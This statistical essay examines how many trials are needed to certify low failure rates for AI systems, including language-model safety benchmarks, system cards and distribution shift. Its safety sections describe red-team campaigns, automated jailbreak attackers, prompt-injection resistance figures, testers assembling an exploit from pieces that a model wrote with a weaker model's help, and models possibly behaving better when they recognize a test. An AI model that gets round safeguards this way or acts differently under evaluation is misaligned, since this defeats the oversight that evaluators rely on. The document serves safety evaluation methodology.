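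According to Sanz-Alonso's *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws are necessary when the weights have infinite variance but the KL divergence is finite. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that $\hat p/p$ approaches 1 as the problem changes exactly when $w/n$ tends to zero for a typical failure. In ordinary testing, this means that $n$ must be much larger than $1/p$. They also study a case in which the inputs are normally distributed and the system fails when a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. Under the best normal sampling distribution, the divergence approaches 0.42 nats as failures become rarer, so the number of draws does not have to grow with $1/p$, but the tester has to know in which direction the failures lie.

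### Being right on every input

Requiring a system to be right on every input, however rare, is much stricter than limiting its failure rate. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculate how many examples it takes to meet such a requirement. In their setup, an unknown neural network computes a function of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A learner chooses points, sees the network's output at each one, and has to reproduce the function to within a fixed error everywhere.

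The proof uses networks that output zero except for a narrow spike. If no example falls inside the spike, the learner can't distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero. A spike with sides of length $s$ occupies a share $s^d$ of the input space, so covering all its possible positions takes on the order of $s^{-d}$ examples. Depth matters because each layer can multiply the slope of the function, and a steeper function can fit a spike of the same height into less space. For 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and a permitted error of 1/1,024, the bound is about $10^{160}$ examples. The bound is the same even if the learner chooses each point after seeing the earlier answers.

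The bound concerns learning a function, while a tester already has a trained system and only has to check it. The spike argument would also apply to a tester who wanted to guarantee from the outputs alone that the error is small at every input, but it doesn't apply to a certificate with a fixed target rate. If inputs are uniform, a spike with sides of length 0.1 in 15 dimensions causes a failure once in $10^{15}$ uses, so a system with no other fault meets a target of at most one failure in 10,000 uses. Learning such networks to a small average error is also feasible, since the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with $d$.

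Real training does leave narrow errors like these. In one illustration from Berner and colleagues, a network that learned a function of one variable from 1,000 examples had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. Their exponential bound is for the worst case, though. It means that every learning method does badly on some network in the class, but they leave open how common such networks are. Knowing more about the function can remove the difficulty. For example, $m$ points exactly determine a polynomial in one variable whose degree is known to be below $m$.

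*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems that reason should nevertheless aim to be right on every input. A valid deduction cannot contain errors, whereas statistical learning guarantees good results only on average and only for inputs like those in training. The paper calls for researchers to pursue exact learning, which means finding the rule that answers every well-formed question correctly. This is equivalent to performing well under every possible distribution of inputs.

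Their main theorem is another two-point argument. If two candidate rules disagree on a random input with probability $p$, then with fewer than $1/(2p)$ random examples, every learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of them. This bound is again linear in $1/p$, but it becomes exponential because two simple rules can disagree extremely rarely. For example, a program that checks whether one 32-bit number is greater than or equal to another disagrees with a program that checks whether it is strictly greater only when the numbers are equal. That happens once in 4.3 billion random pairs, so a learner needs at least 2.1 billion random examples to tell the programs apart reliably, although a single deliberately chosen pair of equal numbers would be enough. A similar bound applies to neural networks that initially favor neither label, even when the target is a single fixed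 rule.

The theorem explains why good average performance does not imply exactness, but it doesn't increase the number of tests needed to certify a failure rate. If ties are as rare in use as in random pairs, a program that gets only ties wrong has more than nine nines of reliability. But if half of all comparisons in use are ties, the same program fails half the time, and a test on random pairs is useless. György and colleagues are right that a certificate for one distribution doesn't guarantee reliability on all of them.

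Exact learning doesn't remove the need for verification either. György and colleagues acknowledge that it might take running a network on all $2^{2m}$ pairs of $m$-bit numbers to confirm that it compares them correctly, and they hope for formal proofs or systems designed to be easier to check. They also trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on logic puzzles with worked reasoning. It solved all the test puzzles of the kind it had trained on and 99.9% of those from a different generator. By their standard it hadn't learned the rule, but it would be a promising candidate for someone who needs a failure rate of at most 1% on both kinds of puzzle.

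They justify the stricter standard partly by arguing that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. We think this goes too far as a rule for certification. The aviation target of $10^{-9}$ per hour also concerns catastrophes, but permits a small risk. The theorem doesn't depend on their examples of language models failing at elementary reasoning, which date from 2025 or earlier. Models have improved greatly since then.

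### Pipelines and calibration

Many AI products pass a task through a chain of steps. In *The Verification Tax*, Jason Wang (2026) claims that the number of labelled examples needed to verify such a pipeline grows exponentially with the number of steps $K$, like $L^K$. If so, ten steps with $L=2$ would need 1,024 times as many examples as a single model with $L=1$.

The quantity that Wang wants to verify is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The constant $L$ limits how sharply this gap can change between nearby levels of confidence. Wang considers passive testing, in which the auditor labels a random sample of $n$ answers. For a model with error rate $\varepsilon$, the best achievable precision in the worst case is of the order of

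$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower bound. MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, shows what this means in practice. For the language model Llama 3.1 405B, with an error rate of 16% and an estimated $L$ of 1.4, the formula gives a precision of 0.025. The same answers determine accuracy to within about 0.006.

To estimate the calibration error to within $r$, the auditor needs on the order of $L\varepsilon/r^3$ answers. If $r$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, this becomes $L/\varepsilon^2$, so each extra nine multiplies the number of answers by 100, compared with ten for certifying a failure rate.

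Jason Wang also identifies a threshold near $n\varepsilon=1$, below which nobody can reliably detect a calibration error as large as $\varepsilon$. At the threshold, a calibrated model makes one error on average, and a model that is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies makes two. Detection improves gradually around this point, although Wang calls it a sharp phase transition. Telling the two models apart with both error probabilities at 5% is the same problem as distinguishing failure rates of $p/2$ and $p$, and a fixed-size test needs about $16/\varepsilon$ answers. The threshold marks the scale at which detection becomes possible, which is again one over the error rate.

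The $L^K$ claim has a weaker basis. Jason Wang shows that the constant for the whole pipeline is at most the product of the constants for its steps, plus one, and then uses this product in the lower bound on the number of answers. But an upper limit on the pipeline's constant can't establish a minimum number of answers, because the true constant may be much smaller. Wang describes the accumulation as worst-case in the paper's limitations. The paper's evidence from real models is one two-stage pipeline, with an estimated constant of 3.05 compared with 1.41 for a single model. The uncertainty interval for the single model ran from 1.13 to 3.02, and results from two stages can't show how the constant grows over ten stages.

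The exponential growth also disappears if the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test. Wang's active-query theorem gives a precision of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, which doesn't depend on $L$ and so has no $L^K$ factor. The published proof is incomplete, because it assumes that a limit on how fast the calibration gap changes also limits how long it can stay near zero. But a simpler scheme gives a precision of order $(\varepsilon/n)^{1/4}$ for any value of $L$. The auditor picks about $\sqrt{n/\varepsilon}$ confidence levels at random, in proportion to how often the model reports them, and labels an equal number of fresh answers at each. In Wang's tests on MMLU with 2,000 answers, active querying gave errors between 0.008 and 0.009 for three models whose estimated constants ranged from 1.4 to 2.5.

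The number of clean runs needed to certify a pipeline's failure rate doesn't depend on $L$. The tester runs the whole pipeline on a fresh input each time and scores the final result, so the number is the same whether the pipeline has one step or ten. Counting failures doesn't require the system to behave smoothly, so the number also stays the same if some steps search the web or call other programs. This kind of testing therefore avoids Wang's conclusion that end-to-end verification is infeasible, which comes from treating such steps as having an infinite constant.

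A longer pipeline does cost more per trial, because every run includes more steps. It is also more likely to fail. If each of ten steps fails independently once in 10,000 uses and any failure ruins the result, the pipeline fails about once in 1,000. Testing the steps separately takes about the same amount of work as testing the whole. Suppose that the tester runs each step about 30,000 times and certifies the pipeline only if no step ever fails. If the steps' failure rates $p_1,\dots,p_K$ add up to at least the target rate $p$, the chance of passing is

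$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^n\ \le\ e^{-n(p_1+\cdots+p_K)}\ \le\ e^{-np},$$

which is about 5%. For ten steps this makes about 300,000 step runs, the same as 30,000 runs of the whole pipeline. The inputs to each step have to follow the distribution that the earlier steps would produce, and the pipeline must not be able to fail when every step has succeeded.

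## Applying the bounds to language-model safety evaluations

Suppose a laboratory sends a new language model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public set that many developers use, and the model gives no harmful answers. The zero-failure rule lets the laboratory claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. It can't claim a rate below one in 1,000, because a model that fails that often still has a 59% chance of answering all 520 requests without a failure. Bringing this chance below 5% takes 2,995 requests.

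Kaur made these calculations in a July 2026 audit of eight evaluation suites. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic because it depends only on the number of prompts in each suite. The table covers five of the eight suites.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
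| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to certify a failure rate below 1%, but none has enough to certify a rate below 0.1%.

The suites also measure different things, as Kaur points out. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are poor evidence of how the model behaves as an agent, with tools and a long stream of emails and files to act on. They concede that this is still an open empirical question. If they are right, a clean run on 2,100 SafetyBench questions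 does not bound how often the model fails as an agent.

### How much a clean result should change our minds

The false-certification probability tells us how often a bad model would pass, but not how much to change our minds about a model that has just passed. To measure that, Kaur compares a dangerous model, which fails at rate $p$, with an acceptable one that fails at half that rate. A run of $n$ clean trials is less likely with the dangerous model, by the factor

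$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}.$$

The odds that the model is dangerous after the test are the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. With 520 prompts and $p=1/1{,}000$, the factor is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the model was as likely to be dangerous as not would now put the probability that it is dangerous at 44%. If one trial fails, the factor is about $2e^{-np/2}$, because the dangerous model is twice as likely to produce the failure. The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into odds.

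| Dangerous model's failure rate | What a clean run favours | What a single failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Acceptable model, by 13.7 to 1 | Acceptable model, by 6.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 200 | Acceptable model, by 3.7 to 1 | Acceptable model, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Acceptable model, by 1.3 to 1 | Dangerous model, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable model, by 1.03 to 1 | Dangerous model, by 1.95 to 1 |

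Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when $p$ is above about $\ln2/n$, which is one in 750 for 520 prompts, and weaker evidence when $p$ is below it. At a rate of one in 100, the dangerous model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence against the dangerous model, though weaker than a clean run. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only when $p$ is between one in 750 and one in 375.

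For rarer failures, a clean run of 520 prompts provides almost no evidence, while one failure favors the worse model by a ratio that approaches two to one. The ratio is no higher because Kaur's acceptable model also fails, half as often. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out.

This comparison is more demanding than a 5% limit on false certification. A model that fails once in 100 uses has a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, but the acceptable model has only a 22% chance. A clean result therefore shifts the odds toward the acceptable model by a factor of 4.5, whereas the factor would be about 20 if the acceptable model were certain to pass.

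How far the odds need to move depends on the costs and on what the laboratory believed beforehand. Let $O$ be the prior odds that the model is dangerous, and let releasing a dangerous model be $L$ times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

$$O\,\Lambda_0\,L\le1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Lambda_0\le\frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

If $L$ is 100 and the laboratory starts from even odds, it needs 915 clean prompts for a failure rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. If it starts from odds of nine to one against danger, it needs about 4,800 for one in 1,000. At 100 to one against, it could release the model under the rule without any test. A regulator who doesn't share the laboratory's optimism can use the false-certification probability instead, which doesn't depend on prior odds.

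Kaur also argues that no feasible benchmark can certify safety below a certain failure rate. With at most 100,000 trials, a run with no failures changes the odds by less than a factor of two if the dangerous model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000. But the limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption. At one trial a second, that many trials take 28 hours, and a laboratory with an automatic judge could run ten times as many, though writing a million prompts that really differ from one another is harder.

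### Similar prompts

Benchmark authors often write prompts from templates and then paraphrase them, so a model that fails on one prompt is likelier to fail on its relatives. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size. If prompts come in families of $g$ and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

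independent ones. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, and only 29% of the sample is left. If AdvBench had this structure, its 520 prompts would be worth 153, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to 1.9%.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a binomial calculation is only a first approximation. For clean runs, though, we can justify it. Let $F$ be the number of failures in one family. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

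$$\Pr(F\ge1)\ \ge\ \frac{(\mathbb{E}F)^2}{\mathbb{E}F^2}\ \approx\ \frac{g\,p}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

when failures are rare. The right-hand side is the chance of seeing a failure in $g/(1+(g-1)\rho)$ independent prompts, so the correction is safe whatever form the dependence takes.

It can also be too harsh. In the beta-binomial model, which Kaur prefers, each family's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. Under this model, a family of 25 prompts with correlation 0.1 is worth about 12 independent prompts, not seven. To certify a rate below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 6,100 prompts under this model and about 10,200 to be safe under any model with the same correlation.

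The tester can't estimate the correlation $\rho$ from a clean run, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They have to estimate it from models that did fail, and assume that the new model's failures would cluster no more than theirs. Writing only one prompt per family avoids the problem.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 include a suite on covert influence campaigns, with 16 scenarios and ten simulated conversations for each. If the conversations were independent, 160 without a failure would support an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate. With a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios, the bound would be 3.5%, and if all ten conversations in a scenario always had the same outcome, it would be 17%. More conversations per scenario would make the estimate for those 16 scenarios more precise but would do little to support a claim about influence campaigns in general.

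### Answers, prompts and campaigns

In the Claude 2 example, the four flagged prompts out of 328 give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. Each prompt had five answers, so if every harmful answer led to a flag, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per answer. Kaur notes that about half the sampled answers to one flagged prompt were bad, so bad answers clustered strongly on that prompt.

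Someone trying to extract harmful help can ask repeatedly, so the chance of at least one bad answer in several attempts matters more to them than the chance on a single attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a measure. An automated attacker gets a budget of attempts, and the language model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Each full budget therefore counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains.

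An adaptive red-team campaign is likewise one trial. If a hundred probes in one campaign draw no harmful answer, treating them as independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.95%, while counting the campaign as one trial gives 95%. To get a second trial, the laboratory has to start again with a different expert, or at least a fresh session that carries nothing over. Anthropic's internal attack program can make up to 400 calls to the model to reach one goal, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic ran it eight times per model. If all eight runs failed on some goal, the upper bound on the program's chance of reaching that goal would be 31%.

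One campaign can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team succeeds in 90% of campaigns against dangerous models and 10% against acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rather than dangerous increase ninefold, because failure had a 90% chance with an acceptable model and only a 10% chance with a dangerous one. Getting the same increase from fixed prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 4,400 clean trials.

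Even when a team has a high success rate, its failures are evidence that a model is acceptable only if the team breaks unacceptable models more often than acceptable ones. If it also breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than one failed campaign by the more discriminating team. Kaur therefore asks laboratories to run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Showing with 95% confidence that a team succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 successful campaigns in a row. The result carries over to the new model only if that model doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test.

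### A judge that makes mistakes

A person or another language model has to decide whether each answer is a failure. Suppose the judge misses a share $m$ of real failures. A model that fails at rate $p$ then produces recorded failures at rate $p(1-m)$, and the zero-failure rule needs about

$$n\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,(1-m)}$$

trials, which is $1/(1-m)$ times as many as with a perfect judge. If the judge misses one failure in five, a four-nines certificate takes about 37,400 clean trials instead of 29,956, and if it misses half, the number doubles. In the AdvBench example with similar prompts, a judge that misses one in five raises the upper bound from 1.9% to 2.4%.

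The laboratory also has to estimate $m$, and for that it needs a collection of known failures. Checking a random sample of the answers that the judge passed won't work, because the missed failures among them are rarer than $p$, and finding them takes even more trials than the original test. If the judge catches 29 out of 29 known failures, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten failures like those. But a good model produces few failures to collect, so most will come from worse models, whose failures may be easier to spot. If the new model fails in a way that the judge never recognizes, no number of trials will reveal it.

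If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a run of 29,956 trials produces about 300 false alarms, so even a perfect model would almost certainly fail the zero-failure test. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would add only about three real failures. We could instead test for the resulting increase in the flag rate, from 1% to 1.01%, but with both error probabilities limited to 5%, this takes about 10.8 million trials. It also works only if we know the false-alarm rate to within much less than 0.01 percentage points.

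A human reviewer who rechecks only the answers the judge flags would read about 300 answers instead of 29,956. The reviewer also has to be very accurate. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, about three remain, and a perfect model passes only 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. Rechecking also can't recover failures that the judge missed, and a reviewer who dismisses real failures adds to the share missed.

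Kaur observes that a stricter judge raises the measured failure rate, which can bring a category into the range a benchmark can test. This helps in comparing models, but it doesn't tighten the bound from a run with no failures. If 299 answers pass a judge that objects to any procedural detail about drugs, the rate of answers with such detail is below 1%. The strict judge would also have flagged seriously dangerous answers, so their rate is below 1% too, but the test gives no tighter limit on them.

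### Several kinds of harm

Anthropic tests harmful requests in 16 policy areas. Suppose a laboratory ran a separate test for each area at 95% confidence and the model failed at exactly the target rate in all of them. The chance of at least one false certificate would be

$$1-0.95^{16}\approx56\%.$$

To keep the total chance of a wrong certification below $\delta$ across $K$ categories, the laboratory can limit the chance in each test to $\delta/K$. This works even if the results are correlated, because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Each category then needs about $\ln(K/\delta)/p$ clean trials. For 16 categories and a target failure rate of one in 100, that is 574 trials each instead of 299, or 9,184 in total. For a target of one in 10,000, it is about 57,700 each, or 920,000 in total. Most of the increase comes from testing the 16 categories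 separately, since the stricter limit slightly less than doubles the number of trials.

The laboratory needs to divide by $K$ when it publishes a bound for each category or certifies whichever categories pass. It doesn't need to do so for a single certificate that requires every category to pass. If any category's failure rate is at or above the target, the model can get that certificate only by passing that category's test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. But good models will often fail to get the certificate. With the zero-failure rule, a model that fails at a tenth of the target rate in every category passes any one category's test 74% of the time and all 16 tests less than 1% of the time.

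Pooling the categories takes fewer tests, but a low overall failure rate can coexist with a high rate in one category. If the 16 categories were equally large and all of Fable 5.1's failures in the consumer product fell in one of them, its overall rate of 0.47% would imply a rate of 7.5% in that category. The failures do cluster to some extent. Without a system prompt, the model did worse overall than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal substances.

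The laboratory's claim would weaken again if AdvBench's 520 prompts were the test for one of 16 categories, each with its own published bound. Still accounting for the similar prompts and imperfect judge, the upper bound would be about 4.6%, or one in 22. The simple calculation gave one in 174 from the same 520 clean answers.

### What recent system cards support

To calculate a bound from a published result, readers need the number of failures and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine reports on models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers, and no information on how much the trials depended on one another. Two cards from September 2026 give more of this information, but not all of it. The table treats Anthropic's stated margins as 95% intervals and the trials as independent.

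| Test | Published result | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, no system prompt | 5.33% ± 0.73% harmful | 6.1% |
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, consumer product | 0.47% ± 0.08% harmful | 0.55% |
| Fable 5.1, outside attack, harmful queries | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Fable 5.1, outside attack, dual-use queries | 2 of 100 | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, attempts to override instructions | 99.99% resisted | Above 0.01%, depending on the number of trials |

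The two entries with counts are the most useful. They come from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers. It tried to extract information on 100 harmful subjects and 100 subjects with both good and bad uses. Each query attacked is one trial, and the bounds apply to the attacker used and to queries like those in the test.

The margins for harmful requests are harder to interpret, because the tables don't give the number of prompts. If each margin came from independent yes/no trials, the consumer product must have had nearly eight times as many trials as the version without a system prompt, and Opus 5 about 14 times as many. Perhaps Anthropic ran some models more often or allowed for clustering, but readers can't tell which from the percentages.

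Perfect scores are reported without a margin of error. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 100% of the time in the consumer product and 84% of the time, ± 6%, without a system prompt. The 6% margin implies about 140 independent conversations. If the consumer product was tested on the same number, its perfect score supports an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate. A model that fails in one conversation in 100 would get a perfect score on a test of that size about a quarter of the time.

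The number of tests can also mislead when the tests aren't independent. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Treating the requests as independent would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate, but they belonged to a much smaller number of attempts, in which the testers adjusted their approach along the way. The result also depends on the definition of failure. In four sessions, the testers obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of its safeguards, because its policy allows the separate pieces that Fable 5.1 wrote.

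OpenAI's figure of 99.99% doesn't certify a failure rate of 0.01% or less, because an upper bound is always higher than the observed failure rate. One failure in 10,000 trials would give 99.99%, with an upper bound of 0.047%, or one in 2,100. Ten failures in 100,000 would lower the bound to 0.017%, which is still above 0.01%. On a related test, in which the malicious instructions come from documents or web pages, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt succeeded independently at the remaining rate of 0.21%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 330 attempts.

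OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with its previous model. That many tasks would be enough for a four-nines certificate if none had led to a confirmed failure. Without the number of flags, however, the comparison gives no upper bound. OpenAI is careful elsewhere in the card, where it gives 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, warns that error rates on deliberately difficult conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, and notes that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

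Some results are reported only as comparisons. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic describes the model's rate of harmless answers as slightly lower than Opus 5's, which doesn't bound either model's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a related problem with the card for Fable 5.1's successor, released in November. The new model's scores in tests of biological capability rose but did not trigger Anthropic's next safety threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have. To certify a model, the laboratory has to set that limit before testing.

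## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Every certificate so far has assumed that the test and deployment distributions are the same, but in practice they seldom are. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives certificates for language models that grade other models' answers. Its certificates allow any test inputs, including jailbreak attempts, but a certificate no longer applies if the mix of prompts changes, and a new one requires fresh labelled data.

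How much can a small change in the mix matter? Let $D$ be the test distribution and $D'$ the deployment distribution, and let $p$ and $q$ be the system's failure rates under each. Failure is an event, so the two rates differ by at most the total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality gives

$$q\ \le\ p+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)}.$$

Suppose a tester has certified a failure rate of one in a million, which takes about three million trials without a failure, and the KL divergence between test and deployment inputs is 0.0001 nats. Language alone could account for a shift this small, if 50% of test requests and 50.7% of deployment requests were in English. But the square root of half the divergence is 0.0071, so the deployment failure rate is only guaranteed to be below about 0.7%, some 7,000 times the certified rate. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 would have taken a hundredth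 as many trials and given almost the same guarantee.

### The exact worst case

Much of this loss comes from Pinsker's inequality, and the binary KL avoids it. If we record only whether each input causes a failure, the data-processing inequality gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D),$$

and the largest $q$ that satisfies this is an upper bound on the deployment failure rate. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, set out why nothing tighter is possible. Take any deployment distribution, and spread its changes evenly, so that every failing input becomes more common by the same factor $q/p$ and every other input rarer by the same factor. The failure rate stays at $q$ and the divergence cannot rise. The evenly spread version has a divergence of exactly $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$, so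 a deployment distribution that reaches the bound always exists on paper.

When both rates are small, the equation depends only on the amplification $x=q/p$:

$$x\ln x-x+1\ \approx\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)}{p}.$$

For a certified rate of one in a million and a divergence of 0.0001 nats, the right-hand side is 100 and $x$ is about 38. The worst deployment rate is therefore $3.8\times10^{-5}$, almost 200 times lower than the bound from Pinsker's inequality. The table gives the worst rate for three certified rates.

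| KL from test to deployment (nats) | Certified at 1 in 10,000 | Certified at 1 in a million | Certified at 1 in a billion | Pinsker, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.027% | 0.0038% | 0.0012% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16% | 0.079% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.68% | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 71% |

Even the exact figures are discouraging. Going from one in a million to one in a billion takes a thousand times as many trials, but at a divergence of 0.01 nats it only halves the worst deployment rate. As $p$ shrinks, the term $q\ln(1/p)$ comes to dominate the binary KL, so the worst rate approaches

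$$q\ \approx\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

Each tenfold reduction in the test failure rate adds only 2.3 to the denominator. The approximation becomes accurate slowly as that rate falls. For a test failure rate of one in a million and a divergence of 0.01 nats, it gives 0.07%, less than half the true value, so a tester should solve the equation numerically.

We can also ask what certified rate would guarantee a given rate in deployment. The answer is roughly

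$$p\ \approx\ q\,e^{-(1+\mathrm{KL}/q)}$$

when the divergence is much larger than $q$. To guarantee four nines in deployment against every shift of up to 0.0001 nats, a tester needs about 189,000 clean trials, six times the usual number. Against every shift of up to 0.01 nats, the number is about $2\times10^{48}$. Here the number of trials really does grow exponentially, in the ratio of the divergence to the deployment target.

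Extra nines of reliability in testing help only if the deployment distribution comes first in the divergence. Putting the test distribution first gives another valid inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)\le\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,D')$, but under it a system that never fails in testing could still fail in deployment at a rate of $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, or about 1% for 0.01 nats, because users may send inputs that the test could never produce. With the deployment distribution first, such inputs make the divergence infinite, so there is no guarantee.

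### Why KL allows so much amplification

Making rare inputs much more common adds little to the KL divergence, because it depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Raising a failure rate from one in a million to one in a thousand makes the failing inputs a thousand times as common, but requires only 0.0059 nats. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study a family of divergences that use a power of the ratio instead. If $R(x)=D'(x)/D(x)$, the divergence of order $k>1$ is

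$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[R^k]-1}{k(k-1)},$$

and KL is the limit as $k$ approaches 1. At $k=2$ the same thousandfold increase produces a divergence of 0.5, about 85 times larger.

A limit $\rho$ on the order-2 divergence therefore protects rare events much better. Until it reaches 100%, the worst deployment rate is

$$q=p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $\rho=0.01$ and a certified failure rate of one in a million, the worst deployment failure rate is 0.014%, compared with 0.16% for the same limit on KL. For general $k$ and a fixed limit, the worst rate shrinks in proportion to $p^{1-1/k}$ instead of $1/\ln(1/p)$. Guaranteeing 99.99% reliability in deployment with $\rho=0.01$ takes about six million trials without a failure, which is a lot of testing but possible.

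The improvement comes from knowing more about deployment. If the share of requests in English rises from 50% to 57% and nothing else changes, both divergences are about 0.0098. They differ much more when a few rare inputs become far more common, and a limit on the order-2 divergence rules out many such shifts that a limit on KL allows. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that the order of the divergence also affects learning. For a class of rules that contains a perfect one, the number of examples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ normally grows as $1/\epsilon$, but it grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ with protection against order-2 shifts. They leave the KL case open and suspect that the growth there may be faster than any power of $1/\epsilon$. The figure of $10^{48}$ trials for certification suggests that their suspicion is reasonable.

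*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) had already proposed Rényi divergences, which also use powers of the likelihood ratio, as an alternative to KL. According to *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019), the Rényi bounds are tighter for sufficiently rare events and the KL bounds are tighter for typical ones, so it makes sense to calculate both and use the smaller. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that if failures have probability $p$ under the test distribution, a KL bound guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches $\ln(1/p)$, because every deployment input could then be a failing one. For a failure probability of one in a million, this threshold is 13.8 nats.

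The most useful fact is a limit on the likelihood ratio. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most $Bp$. In the English example, $B$ is $57/50=1.14$, so a rate of one in a million can rise only to 1.14 in a million. For the same shift, the KL bound allows a rate of about 0.16%, because the divergence alone does not determine which inputs became more common. A tester who can identify what changed, and justify the claim that the rest stayed the same, therefore gets a far better guarantee than the KL bound provides.

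### Estimating the divergence

The tester needs an upper limit on the divergence to use the KL bound, and samples alone cannot establish one. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that the test distribution never produces. The divergence is then infinite, but a log of 10,000 real requests has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. Even if the log does contain one, the absence of that kind from a finite test set doesn't show that the test distribution gives it probability zero.

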